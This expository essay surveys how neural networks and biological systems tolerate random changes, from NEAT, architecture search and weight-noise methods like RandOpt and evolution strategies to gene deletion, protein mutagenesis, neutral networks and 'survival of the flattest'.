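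NEAT does this partly by making some mutations mild. To add a neuron, it splits an existing connection in two. The connection into the new neuron gets a weight of 1, and the connection out of it gets the old connection's weight. If the neuron passed on its input unchanged, the network's output would stay the same. Stanley and Miikkulainen describe the change as slight, but their activation function outputs 0.5 for an input of 0, so the change may not always be slight.

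NEAT also sorts networks into species with similar wiring and weights. It divides each network's score by the number of networks in its species, then gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of its divided scores. Suppose 98 networks score 10 each and form one species, while two networks with a new connection score 8 each and form another. If all 100 competed directly, the two with the new connection would probably die out. After the division, the old species has a total of 98 × 10/98 = 10 and the new one has 2 × 8/2 = 8, so the new species produces 8/18, or 44%, of the next generation.

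This protection is temporary. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's experiments, a species could no longer reproduce if its best score hadn't improved for 15 generations. They first tested NEAT on XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network needs at least one extra neuron between input and output to solve this, and NEAT found a solution in all 100 runs, after 32 generations on average. XOR is an easy task, but the result shows that new neurons can survive long enough to become useful.

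### Evolving designs and training their weights

Later searches adjusted the weights mostly by gradient descent. Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, started with 1,000 very simple networks that had no convolutions, the operations that scan an image for small patterns. Their program repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and made a mutated copy of the other. A mutation could insert or remove a convolution, add or remove a connection that skips layers, or change the size of a filter. The copy inherited its parent's weights wherever the shapes still matched, then trained for 25,600 steps.

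Over five runs, the best networks averaged 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A single run without inherited weights reached 92.2%, and one without selection reached 87.3%. Inheritance clearly helped, but this may be because it lets training accumulate across generations rather than because the parent's weights suited the child's new structure especially well. Without inheritance, every network gets 25,600 training steps in total, which Real and colleagues say isn't enough to train it fully.

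*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) used evolution to find AmoebaNet-A, which was competitive with the best image classifiers of the time. But the textbook chapter *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* notes that random search can come within half a percentage point of more elaborate methods, and concludes that much of the performance comes from hand-designed building blocks. If so, most combinations of those blocks should train well.

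### How similar are neighbouring designs?

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) tested this in *NAS-Bench-101* by training about 423,000 image-classifier designs, each three times at several training lengths. Every network repeats one small module nine times. The designs differ in the module's wiring and in how it uses three operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region.

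Most designs scored above 90% on CIFAR-10, and the best reached 94.3%. Replacing a 3×3 convolution with a 1×1 convolution lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, and replacing it with max-pooling lowered it by 2.0 points. These losses are small, given that each replacement changes the network in nine places.

Ying and colleagues also took random walks through the designs, changing one operation or connection at a time. Designs a few changes apart had similar accuracy, but beyond about six changes the correlation was indistinguishable from noise. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) found that neighbouring designs were less alike in accuracy in this collection than in any other it compared. *LISSNAS* (2023) also reports that the correlation fell steeply, to below 0.3 at a third of the maximum distance.

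A low correlation between distant designs means that one design's accuracy no longer helps to predict the other's, but both are still likely to score above 90% in NAS-Bench-101.

Some of the differences between neighbours are also accidents of training, because the same design ends up with a slightly different accuracy each time. White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, measured the effect on hill climbing, which moves from a design to its best neighbour until no neighbour is better. They started from each of the 15,625 designs in a smaller collection:

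| Accuracy used for each design | Designs with no better neighbour | Starting designs that led to the best one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One training run | 55 | 6.7% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% |

Averaging only three runs removed more than half of the stopping points. So after training, the effects of small design changes are more regular than they appear in single runs.

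Researchers have used language models to propose new designs. *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2026) and *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) both use a language model to drive the search, and *EvoTreeNAD* combines this with evolution guided by the designs' ancestry. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) uses an agent-based approach. A language model can propose several changes that fit together.

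### Changes that stop training from working

NAS-Bench-101 leaves out some of the most harmful changes. All its networks share the same skeleton, and all their convolutions include batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard range. The collection therefore can't show the effect of removing normalization.

Gradient descent adjusts a weight in an early layer based on how changing it would affect the loss. In a simplified network with one number per layer, calculating this effect involves multiplying the slopes of all the later layers. If each of 50 layers has a slope of 0.8, the product is about 0.00001, and the early layers hardly learn. If each slope is 1.2, the product is about 9,100, and the updates are likely to be far too large.

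A residual connection adds 1 to each block's slope, because the slope of x + f(x) is 1 + f′(x). Suppose f′ is 0.1 in 25 blocks and −0.1 in another 25. The product of the 50 slopes is 1.1²⁵ × 0.9²⁵, or about 0.78, but without residual connections its size is only 10⁻⁵⁰. Almost no training signal then reaches the early layers, even though removing the connections deletes no weights.

Real networks don't always fail so completely. When Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual networks in 2015, their plain 34-layer image classifier still trained, but it had a higher error than their plain 18-layer one. With residual connections, the 34-layer network had the lower error. The connections may not be worth having in shallower networks, since Real and colleagues' evolutionary search often tried and rejected them.

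The evidence on normalization in *Net2Net* is less direct. Earlier researchers had built networks of up to 19 layers by training shallower ones first. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens trained networks directly from random weights, with 25 to 47 layers of weights depending on the path through the network. They suggest that batch normalization may have made this possible, but their architecture and optimizer could also have contributed. Other researchers have since trained very deep networks without normalization by choosing the starting weights carefully, so the essential condition seems to be a training signal of a reasonable size.

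*Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* points out that evolution tends to favour designs that train well over those with unstable gradients. The surviving designs therefore make training seem better at coping with random structural changes than it is.

Further training can adapt a network to a structural change only if the gradient still reaches the weights that have to change. When it does, training compensates well for added layers and altered connections, even if they hurt performance at first. Compensating for removed layers is harder to do with little compute, probably because the remaining layers have to relearn what the removed ones had learned over trillions of tokens.

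## Whether random changes can improve a trained network

Adding random noise to a trained network raises its loss on average, but a few noisy variants may still do better than the original. Those few are enough for someone who can test thousands of variants and keep the best. But a network can tolerate noise without having any better variants. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful variants evolvability.

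### How common better variants are

Gan and Isola measure the supply of better variants by solution density. If s(θ) is a model's score on some task with weights θ, and ε is random noise of width σ on every weight, the solution density for a margin m is

$$\delta(m)=\Pr_{\varepsilon}\big[s(\theta+\varepsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big]$$

At m = 0, ties count, so a network that noise didn't affect would have a density of 1, but its density would be 0 at any positive margin.

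Better variants can exist even after training has finished, because the training loss averages over every kind of text. Its slope can be zero while the slopes for math and for poetry are not, as long as they cancel. For a single task, the slope term is then as likely to help as to hurt and grows in proportion to σ, while the harm from curvature grows with σ². Suppose that noise of a certain width gives both terms a size of 0.01 nats:

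| Noise width | Typical size of slope term | Average harm from curvature | Variants that lower the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 31% |
| Original | 0.01 | 0.01 | 16% |
| Double | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2% |

With very little noise, nearly half of all variants improve, but only by tiny amounts. A high density of improved variants therefore means little unless they improve by a meaningful margin.

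Gan and Isola added noise of width 0.005 to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the share of variants that at least matched the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. It rose from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Some of this increase may be due to robustness, because if the same noise harms a large model less, more of its variants will tie with the original. But the share of variants that beat the original by a given margin also rose with size, which robustness alone can't explain.

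Most of the better variants did well on only some tasks. Gan and Isola ranked 500 variants on each of seven tasks, including math, coding, story writing and chemistry, and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. This number is near 0 if the same variants do well on everything and near 1 if success on one task is unrelated to success on another. It rose with model size. Random error in the scores would also push it towards 1, so it is weaker evidence of specialization than it seems.

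To find out where such variants come from, Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue simple curves, then tested 1,000 noisy variants of each on a straight line. Variants of an untrained network all drew nearly the same shape. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so noise couldn't improve it. Variants of a network trained on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes continued the line in many different ways, some better than the original network. Varied training data therefore seems to matter, although Gan and Isola don't claim to know why large language models have so many good variants.

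### Letting the best variants vote

Gan and Isola turned this into a method called RandOpt. It creates up to 5,000 noisy variants of a model, scores each on 200 training questions, and keeps the best 50. Those 50 each answer every new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. No variant depends on another, so they can all run at once. With 2,000 variants on 200 processors, the search took 3.2 minutes and brought a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to 70% on Countdown.

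With equal computation for training, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that train a model on scores for its own answers. However, RandOpt had an advantage because it used 50 votes per question, while PPO and GRPO gave one answer. When the other methods also used 50 votes, their scores rose, and the differences between the methods shrank as training continued.

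The method depends on good pretraining. It didn't improve the smallest GPT-2, and networks with random starting weights scored near zero at every size. Voting also takes 50 times as much computation per answer, but a single model can be trained to imitate the group. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.8% by itself, 76.4% as a group of 50, and 74.9% after training on the group's answers.

Much of the gain came from better formatting. Gan and Isola compared the original Qwen2.5-3B with the 50 voters on 1,319 GSM8K questions. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model found the right number but wrote it in a format the grader rejected, while the voters gave it in an accepted format. On another 12.3%, the original model got the number wrong and the voters got it right. Formatting therefore accounted for about three fifths of the newly correct answers. GRPO's gains also came largely from formatting.

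### Similar gains without changing the weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced these gains and asked whether the gains depended on changing the weights. On Countdown, the unmodified OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6%, and RandOpt raised the score to 90.8%. Adding noise to any single block recovered much of the gain. Within the first block, adding noise to just one weight matrix recovered at least 85% of it.

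They then left the weights unchanged. Each variant was the original model plus a list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, which they added to the token scores before the model picked the highest. Each variant used the same list for every token it generated and every question. For example, if "so" and "thus" have almost equal scores at some point in a solution, the model may pick "so" with one list and "thus" with another, and the two solutions can then diverge and reach different answers. As before, they took a vote among the answers of the best 50 variants.

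The table gives the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with 5,000 variants of each kind and Gan and Isola's original settings. The last column gives the results of a vote among 50 randomly sampled answers to each question from the unaltered model, with no selection.

| Task | One answer, intact model | Noise on weights | Random output biases | Sampling and voting only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
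| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad math) | 27.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| ROCStories (short stories) | 64.0% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

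Across four models and seven tasks, noisy weights and biased outputs showed no statistically detectable difference in 22 of 28 cases. Biased outputs did better in three cases, all on Countdown or GSM8K, and worse in the other three, all on stories or chemistry.

Voting explains most of the improvement. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. A vote among 50 independent attempts will almost always be right, even though a single attempt usually fails. For strong models, any source of variety is enough. Weaker models also benefit from selection. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 12.5% on Countdown with one answer, 24.9% with sampling and voting, 33.2% with selected noisy weights, and 40.4% with selected output biases.

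Selection can also raise a model's score without making it more skilled. On the chemistry task, which asks for the type of a reaction, both methods brought all three Qwen models to exactly 31.9%, the score a model would get by always naming the most common type. Qwen2.5-1.5B had started at 6.3%.

The best single variant for Countdown scored 11 points higher than the original OLMo model on the 200 questions used to select it, but only 2.4 points higher on new ones. Selecting a variant by its score on a set of questions inflates that score, as also happened in the searches for layers to repeat. When Dufour and colleagues altered one component at a time, the variants' scores often had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, enough for the best of a few thousand to appear 7 to 10 points better by luck alone. In a further test on 200 new questions, selected variants averaged 69.7%, random ones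 69.4% and the original 67.7%.

Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't rule out useful structure in the weights around a trained model. Their language experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion. The two groups also used different amounts of noise. Dufour and colleagues argue that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the output scores in proportion to the noise. This approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in OLMo's top token at a noise width of 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where the argument is much weaker. A more systematic search might also find better variants than random sampling does.

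### Bringing out abilities the model already has

Some individual variants do improve on new questions without any voting. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain them by comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. They found that most of the change fine-tuning makes to a model's internal signals is the same for every input. They then froze 18 models and trained only one list of numbers per layer, which they added to the residual stream for every question. Over 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while a standard fine-tuning method reached 74.5%. Since the added numbers are the same for every question, any difference between the answers must come from the original model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and the added numbers only brought it into use.

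An approximate push also works. For nine other behaviours, such as answering in French or applying a letter cipher, half the gain typically remained when the push was multiplied by anything from 0.61 to 1.86 or rotated by up to 50 degrees from its trained direction. Random noise on the weights also pushes the internal signals, so it should sometimes produce a push within these ranges by chance, and more often when the ranges are wide.

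To test this, Gröger and colleagues drew 300 noisy variants at each of several widths, kept the 20 that did best on 32 questions, and retested those on 64 new ones. They counted a variant as an expert if it wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 points in the retest. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. In Qwen2.5-3B, 87% of the retested variants qualified, but in ten models at most 3% did, and with only 64 questions, those few could have qualified by luck.

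Model size didn't predict success here. The share was 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and 12% in Qwen3.6-27B, perhaps because a strong model has less room for a 10-point gain. Gan and Isola also traced most of the improvement in Qwen2.5-3B to formatting, so many of its experts may just format their answers better.

Experts were much rarer for the nine other behaviours, appearing in 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour. None appeared in the quarter of combinations with the narrowest regions, compared with 17% in the widest quarter. This supports the explanation, but much remains unexplained. When Gröger and colleagues trained a constant push to imitate the GSM8K experts, it reproduced only 48% of the experts' improvement. The same training reproduced 92% of the improvement when the model being imitated also used a constant push.

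A constant push also can't supply a missing ability. Gröger and colleagues tested two models on an invented rule in which the right answer depends on the number of vowels in a list of made-up words. They could not read the answer from the internal signals of either unaltered model. A constant push left both models near chance, at 36–37% accuracy with three possible answers, while fine-tuning that changed the weights reached 52–55%. If random variants work mainly by pushing a model towards what it can already do, they should have the same limit.

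### Evolution strategies

RandOpt uses only the best 50 variants and ignores what the other 4,950 scores reveal. An evolution strategy uses every score and repeats the process many times. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes the steps. The program makes N noisy copies of the model, scores each one, and standardizes the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. It then moves the original weights by a weighted average of the noise:

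$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, zᵢ is its standardized score, and α sets the step size. Suppose one copy raises a certain weight by 0.01 and scores 62, while another lowers it by 0.01 and scores 58. Their standardized scores are 1 and −1. Both copies therefore contribute to raising the weight, the second because lowering it went with a worse score.

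The result is a rough estimate of the gradient that requires only running the model and scoring its output. This is useful when gradient descent can't easily use the score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, for instance, scores how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Running the model without computing gradients also takes less computation. Gan and Isola estimate that each answer takes a quarter as much as in GRPO and a seventh as much as in PPO.

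Many researchers thought evolution strategies couldn't work for large models. In a model with a billion weights, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.00003, so nearly all of each step is irrelevant to the task. But Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. It probably works because the loss is nearly flat in most directions, so the irrelevant part of each step does little harm while the small useful part accumulates.

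Repeating the cycle of sampling and averaging random changes matters. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of RandOpt's selected variants into a single model, it scored 68.4% on Countdown, only slightly above the original model's 66.6%. The average of 50 independent noise vectors is about seven times shorter than each vector, so the averaged model lies close to the original. An evolution strategy can take larger steps and samples new noise around the model's new position after each one.

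The method also favours robust networks, because it maximizes the average score of the noisy copies instead of the original's score. If one set of weights scores 90 but its noisy copies average 70, and another scores 85 with copies that average 82, the method favours the second.

### Safe mutations

An evolutionary search can also make its mutations less destructive. In *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) scale the noise on each weight by how strongly that weight affects the network's output. For a weight w, a set of I recorded inputs and outputs y_k, the sensitivity is

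$$S_w=\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\left|\frac{\partial y_k(x_i)}{\partial w}\right|\right)^2}$$

and the mutation adds δ/S_w instead of the original noise δ. The slopes here are those of the output, not of the error, so the method limits how much behaviour changes without favouring better behaviour. Selection does that afterwards.

Suppose one weight has a sensitivity of 10 and another has a sensitivity of 0.1. Adding noise of 0.01 to each changes the output by 0.1 and 0.001, respectively. Shrinking all the noise tenfold makes the first change safer, but the noise on the second weight then has almost no effect, so the search can't explore that weight. Dividing the original noise by each weight's sensitivity gives noise of 0.001 and 0.1, and each changes the output by 0.01.

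Lehman and colleagues first evolved a small recurrent network, one that feeds its signals back into itself, to tell whether a sequence of four bits contains an odd number of ones. Evolution solved the task in 17 of 20 runs with ordinary mutations, and in all 20 runs, and faster, with safe mutations. They then applied 50 new mutations of each kind to every network that solved the task. Safe mutations preserved more of a network's performance, whichever kind had been used to evolve it.

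The formula takes a lot of computation, so Lehman and colleagues also tried a faster version that adds up the slopes with their signs before measuring the size of the total. In this version, a weight that raises the output for one input and lowers it equally for another seems to have no effect. In a robot maze with a 16-layer network, the faster version did no better than ordinary mutation, while the full formula succeeded in all 20 runs. But with networks of 32, 64 and 101 layers and up to about a million weights, the faster version succeeded significantly more often than ordinary mutation. Lehman and colleagues could not predict which version would suit which task.

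### Orderly and disorderly variants

Two networks that behave identically can produce very different variants when changed at random. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture but developed in different ways. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running it for every pixel produces an image of the network's entire behaviour, and the same method can show what each neuron does.

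One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and a version of NEAT mutated the networks that drew them. There was no target image, so users could choose whatever looked interesting. Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and converted it into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two images look the same.

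Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. The image usually remained a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the image in ways that had no clear meaning, and almost always broke its symmetry. Symmetric patterns appeared in the early layers of the evolved network, but only at the output of the trained one.

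They call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single feature, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones.

Kumar and colleagues showed selected weights, which could have exaggerated the contrast. They say they chose flattering but broadly representative examples for both networks, and they published the results for every weight. The trained network could also be just as orderly, but along combinations of weights instead of single ones. To test this, they moved the weights in random directions, and the evolved skull still varied meaningfully while the trained one did not.

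The cause of the difference is less clear. Picbreeder's users chose among mutants in every generation, so families of networks with appealing mutants were more likely to survive. Gradient descent trained networks only to match one finished image. The two groups of networks therefore differ in their goal and history of selection as well as their training method. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that evolution towards a fixed target would often produce the same disorder.

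Architecture also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's wiring, replaced most of its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent. Many of its neurons then developed symmetric patterns. They got a similar result by starting with a dense network and repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343. This worked best at a particular depth for each image.

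Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that they could change while an AI model still recognized the picture. Networks from three standard pruning methods scored zero, while networks with the same number of weights from Do and colleagues' method always scored above zero. But a weight that has no effect also counts toward the share, so the score measures robustness better than it measures the orderly variation that Kumar and colleagues described.

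Gradient descent can also produce more orderly networks, without breeding by people, if training includes an extra penalty. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first one's internal signals, and penalized the first network when its signals were hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns. The same penalty helped a small transformer learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The transformer reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with a standard penalty on large weights alone.

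Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether such order matters for further learning. Their simplest example is the V-shaped function |x|, which a hand-built network can compute as

$$y=k\,\big(\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)\big)$$

with k = 1. Changing k alone makes both arms of the V steeper or flatter. They repeatedly fine-tuned such networks to a new slope and back again, using only inputs on the right-hand side, and then measured the error on the left. The hand-built networks forgot much less than networks that had learned the function by gradient descent, and Picbreeder networks showed the same advantage on images.

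The advantage depends on what the network has to learn. An asymmetric target conflicts with the shared weight, and even a symmetric target can break the arrangement if its slope is too far from the old one. All these tests also used tiny networks. Kumar and colleagues extend the idea to language models mainly by analogy. In one of their examples, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. That is consistent with separate, tangled mechanisms for the same sum, but six attempts at two questions can't establish it.

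## Comparison with genes, proteins and brains

Geneticists were deleting genes long before researchers ablated parts of language models. They usually do it to learn what each gene does, but the results also show how much an evolved system can lose and still function.

### Deleting genes

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, most of which carry the instructions for one protein. For *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (2002), Giaever, Chu and colleagues deleted 5,916 of them, one per strain, and put a short DNA "bar code" in each gap. They could then grow thousands of strains in one flask and count the bar codes over time. The more a strain needed its missing gene, the faster its bar code disappeared.

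In a rich medium full of sugar and ready-made nutrients, 1,105 of the genes (18.7%) were essential, meaning that yeast couldn't grow without them. About 15% of the surviving strains grew slowly, at 12% to 90% of the normal rate. Roughly 70% of deletions therefore had no clear effect on growth. This figure depends on the test, as it does for neural networks. An earlier study of 2,026 genes, *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* (1999), found a similar share of essential genes (17%) but detected growth defects in 40% of the strains it measured.

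The bacterium *E. coli* seems to tolerate even more. The Keio collection, a set of single-gene deletions published in 2006, targeted 4,288 genes and produced mutants for all but 303, or 7%. But when Yamamoto, Nakahigashi and colleagues (2009) rechecked the strains in *Update on the Keio collection of Escherichia coli single-gene deletion mutants*, they found 25 genes for which both "deleted" strains still had an intact copy, because the cells had duplicated that stretch of DNA. Fourteen of those genes are probably essential.

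Many of the other genes are dispensable only because a rich medium supplies the nutrients they help the cell make. In *The Genome-Wide Interaction Network of Nutrient Stress Genes in Escherichia coli*, Côté, French and colleagues (2016) count 119 more genes that become essential when nutrients are scarce, which raises the essential share to about 10%. Most of these genes are needed to make amino acids, vitamins or the building blocks of DNA.

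Côté and colleagues then combined deletions of 82 of these genes with nearly every other possible deletion, and grew the 315,400 double mutants in rich medium. If two deletions act independently, their effects should multiply, so strains that grow at 90% and 80% of the normal rate should give a double mutant that grows at 72%. They found 1,881 pairs, or 0.6%, that grew worse than predicted. For example, *E. coli* can either make the vitamin pantothenate or import it, so it survives in rich medium without the importer or without one of the genes for making the vitamin, but not without both. This is the same pattern as in the language models that withstand the loss of any one critical neuron but not of the whole group. A few of the pairs are artefacts, because the procedure for combining deletions needs certain genes.

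Almost every gene seems to matter if it is tested in enough conditions. Rodríguez-López, Bordin and colleagues (2023), in *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning*, grew mutants of fission yeast in 131 conditions, including drugs, foods and poisons. Of 3,506 mutants that each lacked one non-essential gene, 3,492 grew differently from normal in at least one condition. They also cite earlier work on baker's yeast, in which 34% of mutants showed a growth effect in a standard medium and 97% did across many conditions.

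The figure for fission yeast is probably too high. A 10% difference in colony size counted as an effect, each condition had only four repeats, and 46% of the recorded effects were beneficial. If measurement error alone produced such a difference in 3% of tests, 98% of mutants would show an effect in at least one of the 131 conditions. Even so, many "dispensable" genes very likely do something useful outside the laboratory, just as a pruned language model can pass a multiple-choice test but fail when it has to write.

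### Changing one amino acid

A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, and it usually has to fold into a particular shape to work. Replacing one amino acid is a much smaller change than deleting the gene that encodes the protein.

Guo, Choe and Loeb (2004), in *Protein tolerance to random amino acid change*, made random replacements in a human enzyme that repairs DNA. They built three collections of about 100,000 mutants, with averages of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.2 replacements each, and selected the mutants that still worked. From the surviving shares they estimated that one random replacement has a 34% chance of disabling the enzyme, give or take 6 points. If replacements act independently and their number varies randomly around an average of m, the share of working mutants is

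$$e^{-0.34m}$$

which gives 47%, 21% and 12% for the three collections. Data from other proteins gave similar estimates.

More recent experiments test nearly every possible replacement one at a time, and their results vary more. *Predicting antifolate resistance in the unculturable fungal pathogen Pneumocystis jirovecii*, a study of an enzyme from a fungus that infects the lungs, found 83.5% of replacements indistinguishable from the original and about one in seven strongly harmful. Every replacement was harmless at 71 of the 204 positions tested and harmful at one. In another enzyme, which accumulated mutations over many rounds of selection, 67% of replacements were clearly harmful. Some of this variation comes from real differences between proteins, and some comes from the tests, because a stricter test classifies more replacements as harmful. For example, if a cell makes twice as much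 of an enzyme as it needs, a mutant enzyme that works half as well will pass a lenient test.

Proteins also have something like a margin. A protein that is more stable than it needs to be can absorb the first few destabilizing replacements before it fails. *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains* (Beltran, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how 563,534 replacements changed the amount of protein in living cells, which depends largely on stability. Of the replacements that doctors classify as harmless, 40% detectably destabilized the protein, and 16% did so strongly. For disease-causing replacements, the figures were 61% and 48%. So a replacement can be harmless to a person's health and still leave the protein less able to withstand the next one.

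The most fragile positions are usually in a protein's tightly packed core, while those on the surface tolerate more changes. Language models also have weak points, but a protein has so many more that a few random amino acid replacements will usually hit one.

### Where an evolving population settles

If a mutation leaves a protein working, the mutant can mutate again. Genotypes (complete genetic sequences) that have the same function and are linked by single mutations form a neutral network, a term unrelated to artificial neural networks. A population can drift across a neutral network, changing its genes a great deal without losing the function.

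Large networks of this kind form because sequences with the same shape cluster together. An RNA molecule 12 letters long, with four possible letters at each position, has 36 neighbours one mutation away. *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness* (Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues, 2015) reports that 85% of these sequences don't fold at all and the rest fold into 57 shapes, so an average shape belongs to about 0.26% of sequences. If shapes were scattered at random, a sequence would have only 0.1 neighbours of the same shape on average, and most sequences would have none. Clustering makes such neighbours far more common than this.

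Van Nimwegen and colleagues worked out how a large population spreads over a neutral network when every mutation that leaves the network is nearly fatal. Suppose only three genotypes work and they form a row, A–B–C, so that A and C each have one neutral neighbour and B has two. A population spread evenly over them would average (1 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1.33 neutral neighbours per member.

But A and C lose more of their offspring to fatal mutations than B does. Let a, b and c be the shares of the population at each genotype. Unmutated offspring don't alter the proportions, because every genotype keeps the same fraction of them. Mutants arrive at A only from B, and at B from both A and C. For the proportions to stay constant, the arrivals at each genotype must be the same multiple λ of its share:

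$$\lambda a=b,\qquad \lambda b=a+c,\qquad \lambda c=b$$

Substituting the first and last equations into the middle one gives λ² = 2, so λ is √2, or about 1.41. The shares are 29% at A, 41% at B and 29% at C. The average number of neutral neighbours is therefore 0.29 × 1 + 0.41 × 2 + 0.29 × 1 ≈ 1.41, the same as λ.

This is true of any connected neutral network. List the genotypes along both sides of a table, and write 1 where two of them are neighbours and 0 elsewhere. This table is the adjacency matrix G, and the stable shares p satisfy

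$$G\,p=\lambda p$$

where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Adding up all the rows gives the average number of neutral neighbours on the left and λ on the right, since the shares add up to 1. The mutation rate has dropped out, as has the fitness of the genotypes outside the network.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the result on a simulated population of 18-letter RNA molecules. The 51,028 sequences in one neutral network had between 1 and 24 neutral neighbours out of a possible 54, with an average of 12.0. The largest eigenvalue was 15.7, and the average number of neutral neighbours in a population converged on that value whether the population started from robust or fragile sequences.

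The simulation did not reward robustness directly. At a mutation rate of 0.5 per copy, 61% of the copies of a sequence with 12 neutral neighbours have the right shape, compared with 65% for a sequence with 15.7. At a rate of 0.01, the difference is only 0.07 percentage points, so a population takes much longer to reach the same final state.

The effect also disappears in small populations. If the population size times the mutation rate is well below 1, the population usually shares a single genotype, which changes over time and spends equal time at each point on the neutral network. In the simulations, the average number of neutral neighbours stayed near 12.0 when this product was below 1 and reached 15.7 only at around 500. Ordinary training updates a single neural network with no mutated offspring, so this mechanism can't explain why trained networks are robust, though an evolution strategy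 comes closer to meeting its conditions.

Biologists have other explanations for robustness. Cells have to cope with heat, shortages and random fluctuations in the number of each molecule, and a protein or pathway that withstands these often withstands mutations too. Some robustness may also come simply from the way molecules fold or reactions combine. These explanations apply more easily to neural networks because they don't require a population.

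### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, a robust organism can outcompete one that reproduces faster. In 2001, Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time. They called the effect "survival of the flattest" because the winners occupy a low but broad plateau of fitness instead of a high, narrow peak.

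Suppose a fast type leaves 10 offspring but only 20% of its mutations are harmless, while a slow type leaves 8 and 70% of its mutations are harmless. If all other mutations are fatal, the number of working offspring is:

| Share of offspring with a mutation | Fast type | Slow type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 36% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.8 |

The resemblance to flat minima goes beyond the name. In both cases, what matters is performance minus a penalty that grows with the amount of mutation and the sensitivity to it. For example, suppose a sharp minimum has a loss of 2.0 and a trace of 100,000, while a flat one has a loss of 2.1 and a trace of 40,000. With weight noise of width 0.001, the expected losses are 2.05 and 2.12, so the sharp minimum is better. At a width of 0.002, they are 2.20 and 2.18, so the flat one is better.

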